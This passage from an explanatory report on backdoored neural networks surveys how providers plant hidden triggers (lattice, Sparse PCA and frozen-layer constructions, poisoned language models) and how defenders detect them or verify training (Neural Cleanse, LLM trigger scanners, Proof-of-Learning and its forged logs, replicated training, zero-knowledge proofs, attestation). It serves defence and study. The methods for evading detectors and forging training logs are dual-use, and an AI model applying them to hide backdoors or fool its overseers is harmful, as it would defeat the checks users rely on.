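ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t)

is 0 if t is negative and 1 otherwise, so two ReLU units can replace one step unit, and step units can implement any logical rule. The replacement takes more units, and possibly more layers. An exact depth rules out some constructions too. Goldwasser and colleagues can make any network immune to further training by adding one layer and some extra units, but this works unnoticed only if the specification has a layer to spare.

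Goldwasser and colleagues think the lattice version resembles a naturally trained network, but they couldn't prove that it is undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

### How much room does a backdoor need?

All of these constructions need spare capacity. The lender's task requires only the sum of the inputs, so one unit can replace the three that copy them. The trigger needs a second unit, so the smallest backdoored model has two.

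A network with a single ReLU unit cannot implement the backdoored model. As all three inputs increase together from 0 to 1, the difference between the network's two output scores can only rise or only fall, so its decision can change at most once. The backdoored model's decision has to change twice, because it must approve (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), refuse (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and approve (1, 1, 1).

Even a small network can hide a backdoor if the data leave some inputs unused. Suppose x₃ is always 0 for ordinary applicants and the lender wants to refuse anyone with x₁ + x₂ above 1. A single unit can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃) as the "refuse" score, with the "approve" score fixed at 1. This gives the right decision for every ordinary applicant, but setting x₃ to 1 gets anyone approved. Gu and colleagues used a similar unused input in their digit images, a corner that was always dark.

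*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives a general condition for when models that choose between two answers can be backdoored. It defines memorization capacity as the largest number k of separate sets of unusual inputs that a family of classifiers can label in all 2ᵏ possible ways while still answering correctly on ordinary data. If the capacity for triggered inputs is above zero, a backdoor attack exists, and if it is zero, the attacker cannot succeed. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the main results.

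Manoj and Blum assume an honest trainer whose data an attacker has poisoned. A dishonest provider has more freedom, but the zero-capacity result seems to apply to them too, because it depends on which classifiers the family contains, not on how anyone finds them. However, the result requires perfect answers on ordinary data, and real users accept some errors. If an honest network would reach 99.5% accuracy and the user accepts anything above 98%, the provider can add a backdoor that lowers accuracy by just under 1.5 percentage points, and the user will still accept the network.

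A model's capacity for a backdoor also depends on the data. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, Manoj and Blum show that a backdoor is possible whenever the data occupy fewer dimensions than the inputs have. If they occupy far fewer, even a trigger in a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like. Images are a plausible case, since most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a photograph.

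Experiments on larger networks show that they often have plenty of spare capacity. In Guo, Wu and Weinberger's work, ten networks for the same task shared one ResNet50, and average accuracy fell by 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell more with the smaller ResNet18, as expected if sharing depends on spare capacity. None of the experiments described here shrank a network until a backdoor no longer fit, so they don't give a user a safe size to specify.

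A user could leave less room for a backdoor by ordering the smallest network that does the task, but to find it they would have to train networks of several sizes, which is the work they wanted to outsource. A smaller network may also be less accurate, and the provider may still be able to build a backdoor from units that the task needs.

Limiting the size of the weights is another way to narrow the family. Manoj and Blum prove that this can work for linear classifiers when the trigger changes an input by no more than the margin, the distance between ordinary data and the decision boundary. A suitable limit then prevents any classifier from fitting both the clean data and a large enough set of backdoored examples with the required margin. The proof doesn't cover larger triggers or deep networks.

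## Can inspecting the weights settle the matter?

A structural audit does not catch a backdoor in the weights, but a user who has the weights can search them for a trigger. A program can use the weights to calculate exactly how each output changes with each input, whereas a tester who can only send queries has to estimate this from thousands of answers.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, set the pattern for later detectors. For each class t, it runs the same kind of search as the black-box methods described earlier, but uses the weights to find the change Δ that minimizes

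average loss(f(x + Δ), t) + λ‖Δ‖₁

where ‖Δ‖₁ adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels and λ sets how much size counts. In an honest network, every class should need a fairly large change, because the same change has to make any sign look like a speed limit sign, for example. A backdoor gives one class a shortcut. If nine classes need a change of about 100 and the tenth needs only 18, Neural Cleanse flags the model.

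This works well for stickers and other small patches. Choudhary and colleagues note that it can miss triggers spread over the whole image, such as a blended pattern or slight warping. Two later methods widen the search. FeatureRE looks for the trigger in the network's internal representation of the image, and UNICORN searches the image and the representation together.

### Scanning language models

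Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so scanners for language models often work differently. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) relies on the tendency of language models to memorize training text. It samples text from the suspect model, which may reproduce some poisoned training examples, and looks for strings that recur. It then ranks these strings by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each word influences the others.

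Attention can help a scanner check candidate triggers it already has. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention in backdoored BERT models, an older type of language model, concentrates on the trigger words. This happens only when the trigger is in the input, so the scanner has to find its candidates some other way.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the scanner's results on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produces the same output (87.8%), and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose backdoor produces insecure code, which varies between outputs. No false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up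 to 21%, by the calculation used earlier for accuracy tests.

The scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed string and that the model will leak it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the second assumption on a model whose backdoor makes it obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. This tested the sampling step on one model, not the whole scanner, and a user could easily draw more samples. But the user would still have to recognize the rare relevant output among hundreds of harmless ones. The relevant output stood out when the researchers scored the outputs by comparing the suspect model with a second model, but a user may not have a second model to compare.

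Khilar found triggers without running the model, by calculating a statistic from the fine-tuned weights and ranking every token in the vocabulary. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the test triggers, and the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. Providers who adapt their backdoors to the detector have evaded several detectors, including this one. The method found none of 16 triggers when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers it uses and filled those layers with other weights or noise.

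Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. On models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, simple classifiers of this activity reportedly achieved an AUROC above 99%, where AUROC is the chance that a triggered case scores higher than an ordinary one. These classifiers can flag a trigger when it appears, but a user can't use them to find out beforehand whether the model has a backdoor.

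### Random features with a secret direction

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for one type of network, no efficient backdoor detector can work unless a widely trusted cryptographic assumption is false. For other networks, a detector that misses a backdoor may only need improving.

The network uses random Fourier features, an established method with one hidden layer. It computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

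where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of gᵢ and x and adding up the results. An honest provider draws every entry of gᵢ from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and every bᵢ at random between 0 and 1. These numbers then stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

A dishonest provider first chooses a secret vector bk. It then draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine:

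cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Adding bk to any input therefore reverses the sign of every feature and flips the answer, whatever output weights training produced. Suppose two features have the values 0.8 and −0.3, with output weights 1 and 2. The sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the answer is +1. With bk added, the features become about −0.8 and 0.3, the sum is about −0.2, and the answer is −1.

Anyone who knew the secret direction could see the tampering, because the gᵢ bunch at regular intervals along it. In every other direction they look like ordinary Gaussian samples. Tests based on averages and correlations don't reveal the bunching, so the tester has to find the direction first.

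This is where the lattice assumption comes in. In a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, a solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is Gaussian. Either z is random between 0 and 1, or a secret vector s determines it through

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where e is a little noise, γ is a scaling factor and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The solver has to say which. For suitable γ and noise, this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, the problem behind much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. An efficient detector for the backdoor would solve it.

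The guarantee holds even if the tester sees all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The provider tampers only with those random numbers, so evidence of correct training would have to cover them too.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its secret is a sparse direction, one with few non-zero entries, along which the random weights vary more than they should. Finding that direction is the Sparse PCA problem.

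### What one leaked example gives away

The provider activates the cosine backdoor by adding the same vector to every input:

x′ = x + bk, so bk = x′ − x

An applicant who buys one cleaned profile from Snoogle can subtract the original from it and use the difference to clean anyone else's profile. The signature backdoor prevents this because each signature works for only one input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can both prevent this copying and stay hidden from a tester who reads the weights.

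The bank can also use the leak. If one customer gives it both versions of an application, the bank can add the difference between them to its held-out applications, and nearly every decision should flip. That would be very strong evidence of a backdoor, though the bank could not have obtained that evidence from the weights.

The key may also be less useful than it appears. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what an efficient attacker can do without the key. They report that the 2022 lattice backdoor has a strength below one, meaning that someone without the key can produce better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

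Honest random-feature networks are probably vulnerable to small malicious changes too. Anyone can check whether an adversarial example works, so if an attack succeeded much more often on backdoored networks than on honest ones, its success rate would reveal the backdoor and contradict the proof that it is undetectable. The bank therefore has reason to worry about small malicious changes to applications even if Snoogle is honest.

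It also limits the 2022 paper's broader conclusion about certifying robustness. That argument requires a training method that, when followed honestly, produces models that no small change to an input can fool. If a provider could plant an undetectable backdoor in such models, no efficient test could certify a model as robust, because any test that passed the honest models would also pass the backdoored ones. The argument is sound, but training with random Fourier features doesn't seem to meet its requirement.

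### Hiding a direction in a pretrained classifier

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues applied the Sparse PCA idea to networks that people use in practice. They described a backdoor for a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-Small. These networks turn an image into a list of d numbers, then pass the list through one or more fully connected layers to get the class scores. The attack changes only those layers.

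Let w be the incoming weights of one unit in such a layer. The paper compares two altered versions:

noisy reference: w + η
backdoored: w + η + ξs

The noise η is Gaussian, with variance τ² in each entry. The secret direction s has length 1 and k non-zero entries, where k is about √d. The multiplier ξ is a random number with variance σ², drawn separately for each unit.

A program makes the trigger by adjusting a faint pattern, which changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels, until the pattern shifts the list of numbers along s. A shift of β changes the unit's total input by βξ. The provider gives the largest ξ to the class it wants the network to choose. In a network with several fully connected layers, the units with the largest ξ in one layer pass the signal to the next. ResNet-18 has only one such layer, so for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 the attack changes 512 × 10 = 5,120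 weights.

The proof turns any detector into a solver for Sparse PCA. In a Sparse PCA puzzle, the solver must tell whether t lists of numbers are pure noise or noise with extra variance along one unknown sparse direction. The solver multiplies the lists by τ, adds them to the original weights and runs the detector on the result. The result is a noisy reference model if the lists were pure noise and a backdoored model otherwise, so the detector's answer solves the puzzle.

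Researchers believe that no efficient program can solve such puzzles when

θ = σ²/τ² is well below k√(log d / t)

where t is the number of altered units. This belief rests on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network. The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. As d grows, the detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero, but the proof doesn't establish how quickly.

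The table gives average results over ten runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

| Images | Network | Accuracy, noisy reference | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
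| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT-Small | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT-Small | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Attack success on traffic signs had standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points across runs. Some of the success also comes from the trigger alone. On house numbers, the ConvNet reference, which has no backdoor, classified 29% of images with the trigger as the target class.

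Choudhary and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on ten backdoored and ten reference models for each row of the table. They define a detector's advantage as the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and reference models that it flags. The mean advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21 respectively, or 0.12 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the difference is absolute and there are so few models, even guessing scores above zero on average. A detector that flagged three models in ten at random would average about 0.16. Neural Cleanse did no better than that, and in four of the nine cases it flagged more reference models than backdoored ones. UNICORN did somewhat better in some cases. It flagged nine of the ten backdoored ResNet-18 models for house numbers, but also four of the ten reference models.

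### Does the proof cover the networks in the experiments?

Measuring accuracy would distinguish many of the backdoored ConvNet and ResNet-18 models in the table from the noisy references, because the backdoored models are about 6 to 9 percentage points less accurate. The formal definition allows this test, since the tester may use the data as well as the weights. A user who knew that an honest ResNet-18 scores about 87% on CIFAR-10 would reject one that scored 78%. ViT-Small is a much more convincing example of a hidden backdoor, because the backdoor lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 points and still works on almost every image.

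More seriously, the planted signal θ in the published settings is hundreds of times stronger than the level below which the problem is thought to be hard. The paper gives θ/k as 128 to 512 for ConvNet, 419 to 1,164 for ResNet-18 and 337 to 660 for ViT-Small. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with d = 512 and t = 10, the hardness level k√(log d / t) is about 0.8k.

By a rough calculation, the noise added to one unit has a length of about τ√d, or 23τ, while the planted part typically has a length of √θ × τ, or between 96τ and 160τ. Someone with the original weights could therefore subtract them and find the ten changes almost parallel. But under the theorem, knowing the original weights shouldn't help.

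Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that θ/k doesn't increase with d across their networks, which is compatible with the theorem's condition. But that condition describes networks as they grow without limit, and it guarantees nothing for a layer with 512 inputs. None of the nine tested settings shows a working backdoor with a signal weak enough for the proof to apply. The three detectors did perform poorly, but this is evidence only about those detectors.

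The choice of direction raises another doubt. Sparse PCA is hard when the direction is random, but in the experiments, the program found a direction to which the network responds strongly, then rotated the coordinates so that this direction counted as sparse. A tester could run the same search. According to the paper, the tester couldn't predict the right direction because different starting points lead to different ones, but this is a plausible argument, not a proof.

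Even where the theorem applies, it compares the backdoored model only with the noisy reference, not with the original weights or a prescribed training run. In the experiments, the reference gave the same answer as the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images. A user who found the original model in a public repository would see that someone had changed the weights, but under the theorem they couldn't tell whether the change included a backdoor.

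A user who ordered a particular training run might retrain only the last layer of the delivered network, which takes little compute, and check whether the provider's layer is at all similar to the result. A provider could probably recover the lost accuracy with a little more training before delivery, but the proof wouldn't cover the new weights.

### A frozen random first layer

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a provider can plant statistically undetectable backdoors, the kind that even unlimited computing time doesn't expose, in deep networks that meet three constraints:

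1. The first layer is an m × n table A of Gaussian random numbers that training never changes. It compresses n inputs into a smaller number m.
2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can neither magnify nor shrink the distance between two inputs by more than fixed factors.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The provider first picks a secret list z with n entries, each +1 or −1. It then draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, but only among rows that almost cancel against z. For example, the row (0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2) cancels exactly against z = (+1, −1, −1, +1), because 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0. Since every row nearly cancels,

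A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the network gives almost the same output. The paper calls such a pair of inputs a collision.

An honest provider's random table usually has lists of this kind too. With 2ⁿ possible lists, a few will nearly cancel against every row by chance, but under standard lattice assumptions nobody can find one efficiently. The dishonest provider knows one because it chose the list before the table. Since the same table could have come from an honest provider, reading the weights can't show whether the provider knows such a list.

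The two procedures don't produce every table equally often. Choosing z first favours tables with more cancelling lists, in proportion to their number. Bogdanov and colleagues show that this number varies little when m is much smaller than n. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most about

√(m/n)

up to a logarithmic factor. If n is a million and m is a thousand, this comes to about 3%.

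They also give a simple test that almost reaches this limit. A backdoored row has almost no component in the direction of z, so its weights are slightly smaller on average. The tester adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights and suspects the provider if the total is below mn − m/2. For the paper's demonstration network, with m = 256 and n = 784, a rough calculation suggests the test would flag about 58% of backdoored models and 42% of honest ones. This is better than guessing but of little use to someone with a single model.

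### Collisions, not chosen answers

The strength of this backdoor is the ratio of two output distances. One is the smallest distance between the outputs for two different inputs that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve. The other is the largest distance that the key holder gets for x and x + z. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

up to constants and small factors, where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. With n a million and m a thousand, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the key holder has an enormous advantage unless β is also enormous. For the demonstration network, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is 448. The formula then gives a number far below one, so the theorem promises nothing at that size.

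In practice the backdoor can be much stronger. In tests on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the secret list cancelled hundreds of millions of times more closely than the best list that three search methods found. But the undetectability proof doesn't cover cancellation that precise, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that such tables are statistically distinguishable from honest ones. They think efficient tests might still fail to tell them apart, but leave the question open.

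A collision makes the network treat two different inputs alike, but unlike the backdoors described so far, it doesn't let the provider pick a wrong answer. Snoogle couldn't use one to turn a refusal into an approval. At most, it could change every field of an approved application according to the secret list, or a multiple of it, and keep the approval. This would matter if an honest model should have refused the altered application. With images, z looks like random noise, so the provider can add a good deal of this noise without changing the network's answer, but can't make it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

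Like the cosine backdoor, this one reveals its key, since anyone with both inputs can subtract one from the other to get z. The paper also suggests using z as a watermark, which anyone could check with two queries once the trainer revealed z.

The constraints exclude most ordinary classifiers. A standard ReLU can erase the distance between two inputs, so the demonstration uses a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. A final layer that reduces many numbers to ten class scores also breaks the second constraint, so Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures. A separate linear classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate.

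### Obfuscated models

Kalavasis and co-authors (2024) use indistinguishability obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to a broader class of networks, including language models. This cryptographic technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. With it, some guarantees that a backdoor is undetectable to black-box testers can also hold against testers who read the weights.

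Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in this construction must contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary training doesn't produce these, so a user who ordered an ordinary network would have good reason to reject one that contained them. The technique is also currently far too slow for practical use.

### Weights from an ordinary training run

Most users who specify an architecture want a network whose layers have all been through ordinary training. No theorem described here shows that a provider can backdoor such a network so that nobody could distinguish it from one trained honestly by the same procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues present their random-feature result as a proof of concept, and leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights could survive the usual training.

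No theorem shows that inspection will find such a backdoor either. A proof in either direction would need a formula for the weights that ordinary training produces, and researchers don't have one. The evidence for these networks therefore comes from experiments on particular attacks and detectors. As with black-box searches, a clean scan mainly rules out the kinds of trigger the scanner was built to detect, and only if the provider wasn't trying to evade it.

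Users can avoid some of the risk when they write the specification. The random-feature and frozen-layer backdoors both require the provider to choose random numbers that stay in the finished model. A user who wants such a layer can generate the numbers, send them with the specification, and check that the finished model contains them unchanged.

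## Can the provider prove that it trained the model as instructed?

A backdoored model can have weights that look ordinary, but someone must have planted the backdoor by adding poisoned examples, editing the weights or choosing the random numbers. If the provider could show that it did none of these, the user wouldn't need to search the weights for a trigger.

This kind of check needs a complete specification. Training is a calculation,

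final weights = Train(code, data, hyperparameters, random numbers)

and the user can hold the provider to it only after fixing all four inputs. The provider is free to choose anything the user leaves open. A user who fixes everything except the order of the training examples has in effect approved every possible order, and *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* cites an attack that plants a backdoor through the order alone, using only clean examples. A user who is paying for expertise usually can't write such a specification, so these checks mainly suit partially outsourced training.

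### Why two honest runs end with different weights

Even with all four inputs fixed, two honest runs rarely produce identical weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions can change the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Floating-point numbers, the usual format in training, have the same problem, though they keep more digits. Graphics processors add thousands of them in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip, the software library and the timing.

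In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how far these differences spread. They trained a small image network, ResNet-20, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. After one step, the two versions differed by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained networks. By the end of the run, the difference had grown to 95.5% of that distance. A setting that forces the software to add numbers in a fixed order cut this difference to 57%, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and didn't help with the larger ResNet-50.

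A user learns very little by repeating the whole training run and comparing the final weights. The user has to compare short stretches of training instead, and allow some tolerance. A dishonest provider can deviate within that tolerance.

### Logged checkpoints

Jia and colleagues' method, also called Proof-of-Learning, works with short stretches:

1. During training, the provider saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples it used at each step, a digital fingerprint of those examples, and the settings.
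2. The user checks that the first weights look like a random start.
3. For each pass through the data, the user picks the Q intervals in which the weights changed most.
4. The user loads the weights at the start of each chosen interval, repeats the k steps, and accepts the interval if the result is within a distance δ of the provider's next checkpoint.

The method doesn't change the training algorithm, but the user needs more storage to reduce the computing time for checks. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, or roughly 1 MB per checkpoint. Saving one checkpoint for each of the 200 passes takes about 216 MB, but then checking even one interval per pass means repeating the entire run. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the log grows to about 8 GB, and a user who checks five intervals per pass repeats only 13% of the training. The user needs suitable hardware for this, and may have hired a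 provider because they lacked it.

Jia and colleagues designed the method for disputes over who trained a model, and for training split across many untrusted machines. In both cases a cheater wants to avoid work, so they count a forged log as a success only if forging it takes less work than honest training. A provider who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to do more work than honest training requires.

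### Forged logs

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to forge a log by working backwards. The attacker picks the checkpoints first, then alters the training examples until a training step leads from each checkpoint to within δ of the next. To make this easier, the attacker picks starting weights close to the final ones by drawing properly random values and putting the largest where the largest final weight is, the second largest where the second largest is, and so on. These weights pass Jia and colleagues' test for a random start because it checks only the values in each layer, not their arrangement.

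A user who supplied the training data can detect the altered examples, because their fingerprints won't match those of the user's own copies. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, also found that the attack works in fewer cases than it first appeared to. One version has to control 270,000 weights by adjusting images of only 3,072 values each, and neither Fang's team nor Zhang's got it to work. The other version worked only because Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose a long checkpoint interval, although the verifier is supposed to set it.

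Fang and colleagues then found two attacks that need much less computation. In the first, the attacker chooses any final weights it wants, including weights with a backdoor, and logs closely spaced points on a straight line from a random start to those weights as checkpoints. It also claims to have trained with a learning rate close to zero, so the weights barely move when the user repeats an interval. The next checkpoint is also very close, so the user's result matches it within δ. The attacker does no training, the logged data can be random, and the forgery passes even if the user checks every interval.

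The second attack exploits the rule that the verifier checks the largest changes. The attacker does just enough real training, at a high learning rate, to produce the five largest changes in each pass, and fills in the rest by straight-line interpolation. In the experiments, the verifier always picked the five genuine intervals to check.

Both attacks require the attacker to set the learning rate. A user who specified the rate in the order could immediately reject a log that shows a different one, so these attacks are probably less dangerous in partially outsourced training than in an ownership dispute. The user can also pick random intervals to check once the provider has handed over a log that it can no longer change. But random checks often miss a small amount of tampering. If one of 7,800 intervals is false, checking 1,000 of them finds it only 13% of the time.

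Fang and colleagues also suggest a better tolerance. Instead of a fixed δ, the allowed difference shrinks with the size of the change itself:

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the change in the provider's log and g′ is the change the user gets by repeating the interval. Suppose the fixed tolerance is 0.008, the logged change is 0.002 and the repeated change is almost zero. The difference of 0.002 passes under the fixed rule, but under the new one with α = 1, the allowed difference is almost zero and the interval fails. This stopped all the attacks known at the time. Fang and colleagues don't claim that it will stop future ones, because nobody has an accurate model of how rounding noise affects training.

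The small permitted differences can also add up, because each check starts from the provider's own last checkpoint. Fang and colleagues' experiments used a tolerance of 0.8% of the distance between independently trained models. Over 200 checkpoints, deviations in the same direction could total 160% of that distance, though the honest training steps in between would probably reverse some of this drift. Neither attack paper tests whether the remaining drift is enough to insert a backdoor.

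### Repeating parts of the run on several clouds

A user without the hardware to repeat any training can pay other providers to do it. The 2025 replication paper's version of this is called RTTD ("Replicate Training To Detect"). One provider does the whole run in stretches of k steps and returns the weights after each stretch. For some stretches, the user also sends the same starting weights and instructions to other providers, then compares the returned weights.

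RTTD compares the models' behaviour instead of their weights. Its default measure, Zest, covers up different parts of reference images and records how each model classifies the altered images. It then fits linear models to estimate how much each part of an image matters to each model's classification, and compares these estimates between the original models.

The paper's main experiments used 16 servers, eight of them honest, which gives 120 pairs of models. The 28 pairs in which both models come from honest servers should have similar distances, so the program sorts all 120 distances and looks for the 28 consecutive values with the smallest spread. It then tests, at the 1% significance level, whether the main provider's model is as close to seven others as models from honest servers are to each other. The user has to know the minimum share of honest servers in advance, because it determines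 how many consecutive values the program looks for.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* reports that RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers (99.6%) correctly over 15 experiments. RTTD caught all 120 malicious servers, and its only error was to accuse an honest one. The abstract instead gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified. The malicious servers used only eight kinds of attack, so the results are less independent than one might assume from the number of servers.

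Unlike Neural Cleanse, the trigger search described earlier, RTTD doesn't need to assume what a trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models when the provider trained on triggered examples at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. The lower learning rate also defeated RTTD when it compared weights directly, but not when it used Zest. Even an attacker who knew which reference images Zest would use couldn't make a backdoored model look honestly trained.

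Replication finds tampering only in the stretches that the user repeats. In one of the paper's examples, the run has 45 stretches. If the provider tampers with only one of them, and the user repeats a random selection on seven extra clouds, the costs are roughly these:

| Stretches repeated | Chance of including the bad one | Extra training to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% of the original run |
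| 9 | 20% | 140% |
| 45 | 100% | 700% |

The real odds are better than this, since later honest training often removes a backdoor that the provider doesn't keep reinforcing. A sensible user would always repeat the last few stretches, because no later training follows that could remove a backdoor added there. The provider shouldn't know which stretches are last.

The statistical test needs about six honest servers to work well, though they can be a minority of the total. With three clouds, two of them honest, the method still identified the dishonest one when each cloud was sent the same job five times. The method can fail if malicious clouds agree on the same backdoor and aren't outnumbered, because their models then form their own cluster. It can also fail if every cloud uses the same compromised software library. When the learning rate was ten times higher, honest models differed too much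 for the method to find the right cluster. RTTD correctly classified five servers that trained a language model to sort news articles. However, Zest works only for classifiers, and according to the paper, there is no known suitable measure for models that write text.

Repeating the job on several clouds also means giving the training data to several companies, which many users with private data won't accept.

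### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A provider can also produce a mathematical proof that it carried out each training step correctly. It first commits to the data and the model by publishing short strings that fix their contents without revealing them. It then expresses each step as a set of equations between whole numbers and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all. If any step is wrong, the provider has a negligible chance of producing an acceptable proof. Checking the proof takes far less work than training. The proof is called zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

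In partially outsourced training, the user already has the data and receives the weights, so secrecy matters less than correctness. The user should calculate the commitments to the dataset and the model from their own copies, because a valid proof about a different dataset or model is useless to them.

Equations between whole numbers hold exactly or not at all, so the proof cannot tolerate rounding errors. The provider also has to train the model in whole-number arithmetic. Functions such as ReLU, which compare numbers instead of adding or multiplying them, are awkward to express as such equations. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a special proof for ReLU.

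If the provider proves each training step separately, the total size of the proofs grows with every step. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) announced the first version of zkDL with proofs of under 20 kB per step, which could come to about 1.6 GB over a run of 78,000 steps. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present Kaizen, a system that avoids this. Each Kaizen proof covers the current step and also confirms that the previous proof was valid. The user needs to check only the last proof, and its size doesn't depend on the number of steps.

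Producing the proofs is the slow part. IACR's announcement reports under a minute per step for a network with 200 million parameters. The later version of the paper by Sun and colleagues reports less than a second per step for a network of just over 10 million. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports "tens of seconds" for the smaller size, so the published figures warrant some caution. For a run of 78,000 steps, producing the proofs adds about 22 hours at one second per step and 54 days at one minute per step.

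Proving the training of large language models is much further off. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) still described proving the full training of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, as too computationally demanding to be practical. Although its name stands for a proof of training, its method has the provider commit to a finished model and prove how well that model predicts texts chosen by an auditor. For the operations it covers, this proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. This is in effect a certified accuracy test, and a backdoored model could pass it as easily as any other accuracy test.

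In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation in another way, by proving that a model is close to the best possible solution instead of verifying the whole training process. This makes sense for simple models with one best solution, such as logistic regression, but deep networks have many good solutions, some of which contain backdoors.

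### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an area that the machine's owner can't normally read or change. To show the user what ran there, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called an attestation, can also include fingerprints of the training data and the final weights. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprints with ones they calculate themselves.

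The provider can train with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the user doesn't need to repeat any steps. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data whenever it leaves the protected area. Training that stays on one graphics processor should therefore slow down less than training that constantly exchanges data among many.

To rely on attestation, the user has to trust the manufacturer, the processor's internal software and the physical security of the machine. Physical security is a particular problem here because the machine belongs to the provider. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors and showed that someone with such keys could also pretend to be running a job on Nvidia's protected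 graphics hardware. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against this kind of physical access. Attestation is therefore better at ruling out interference by a rogue employee or an outside hacker than by a provider willing to open its own servers.

### A correct run with chosen random numbers

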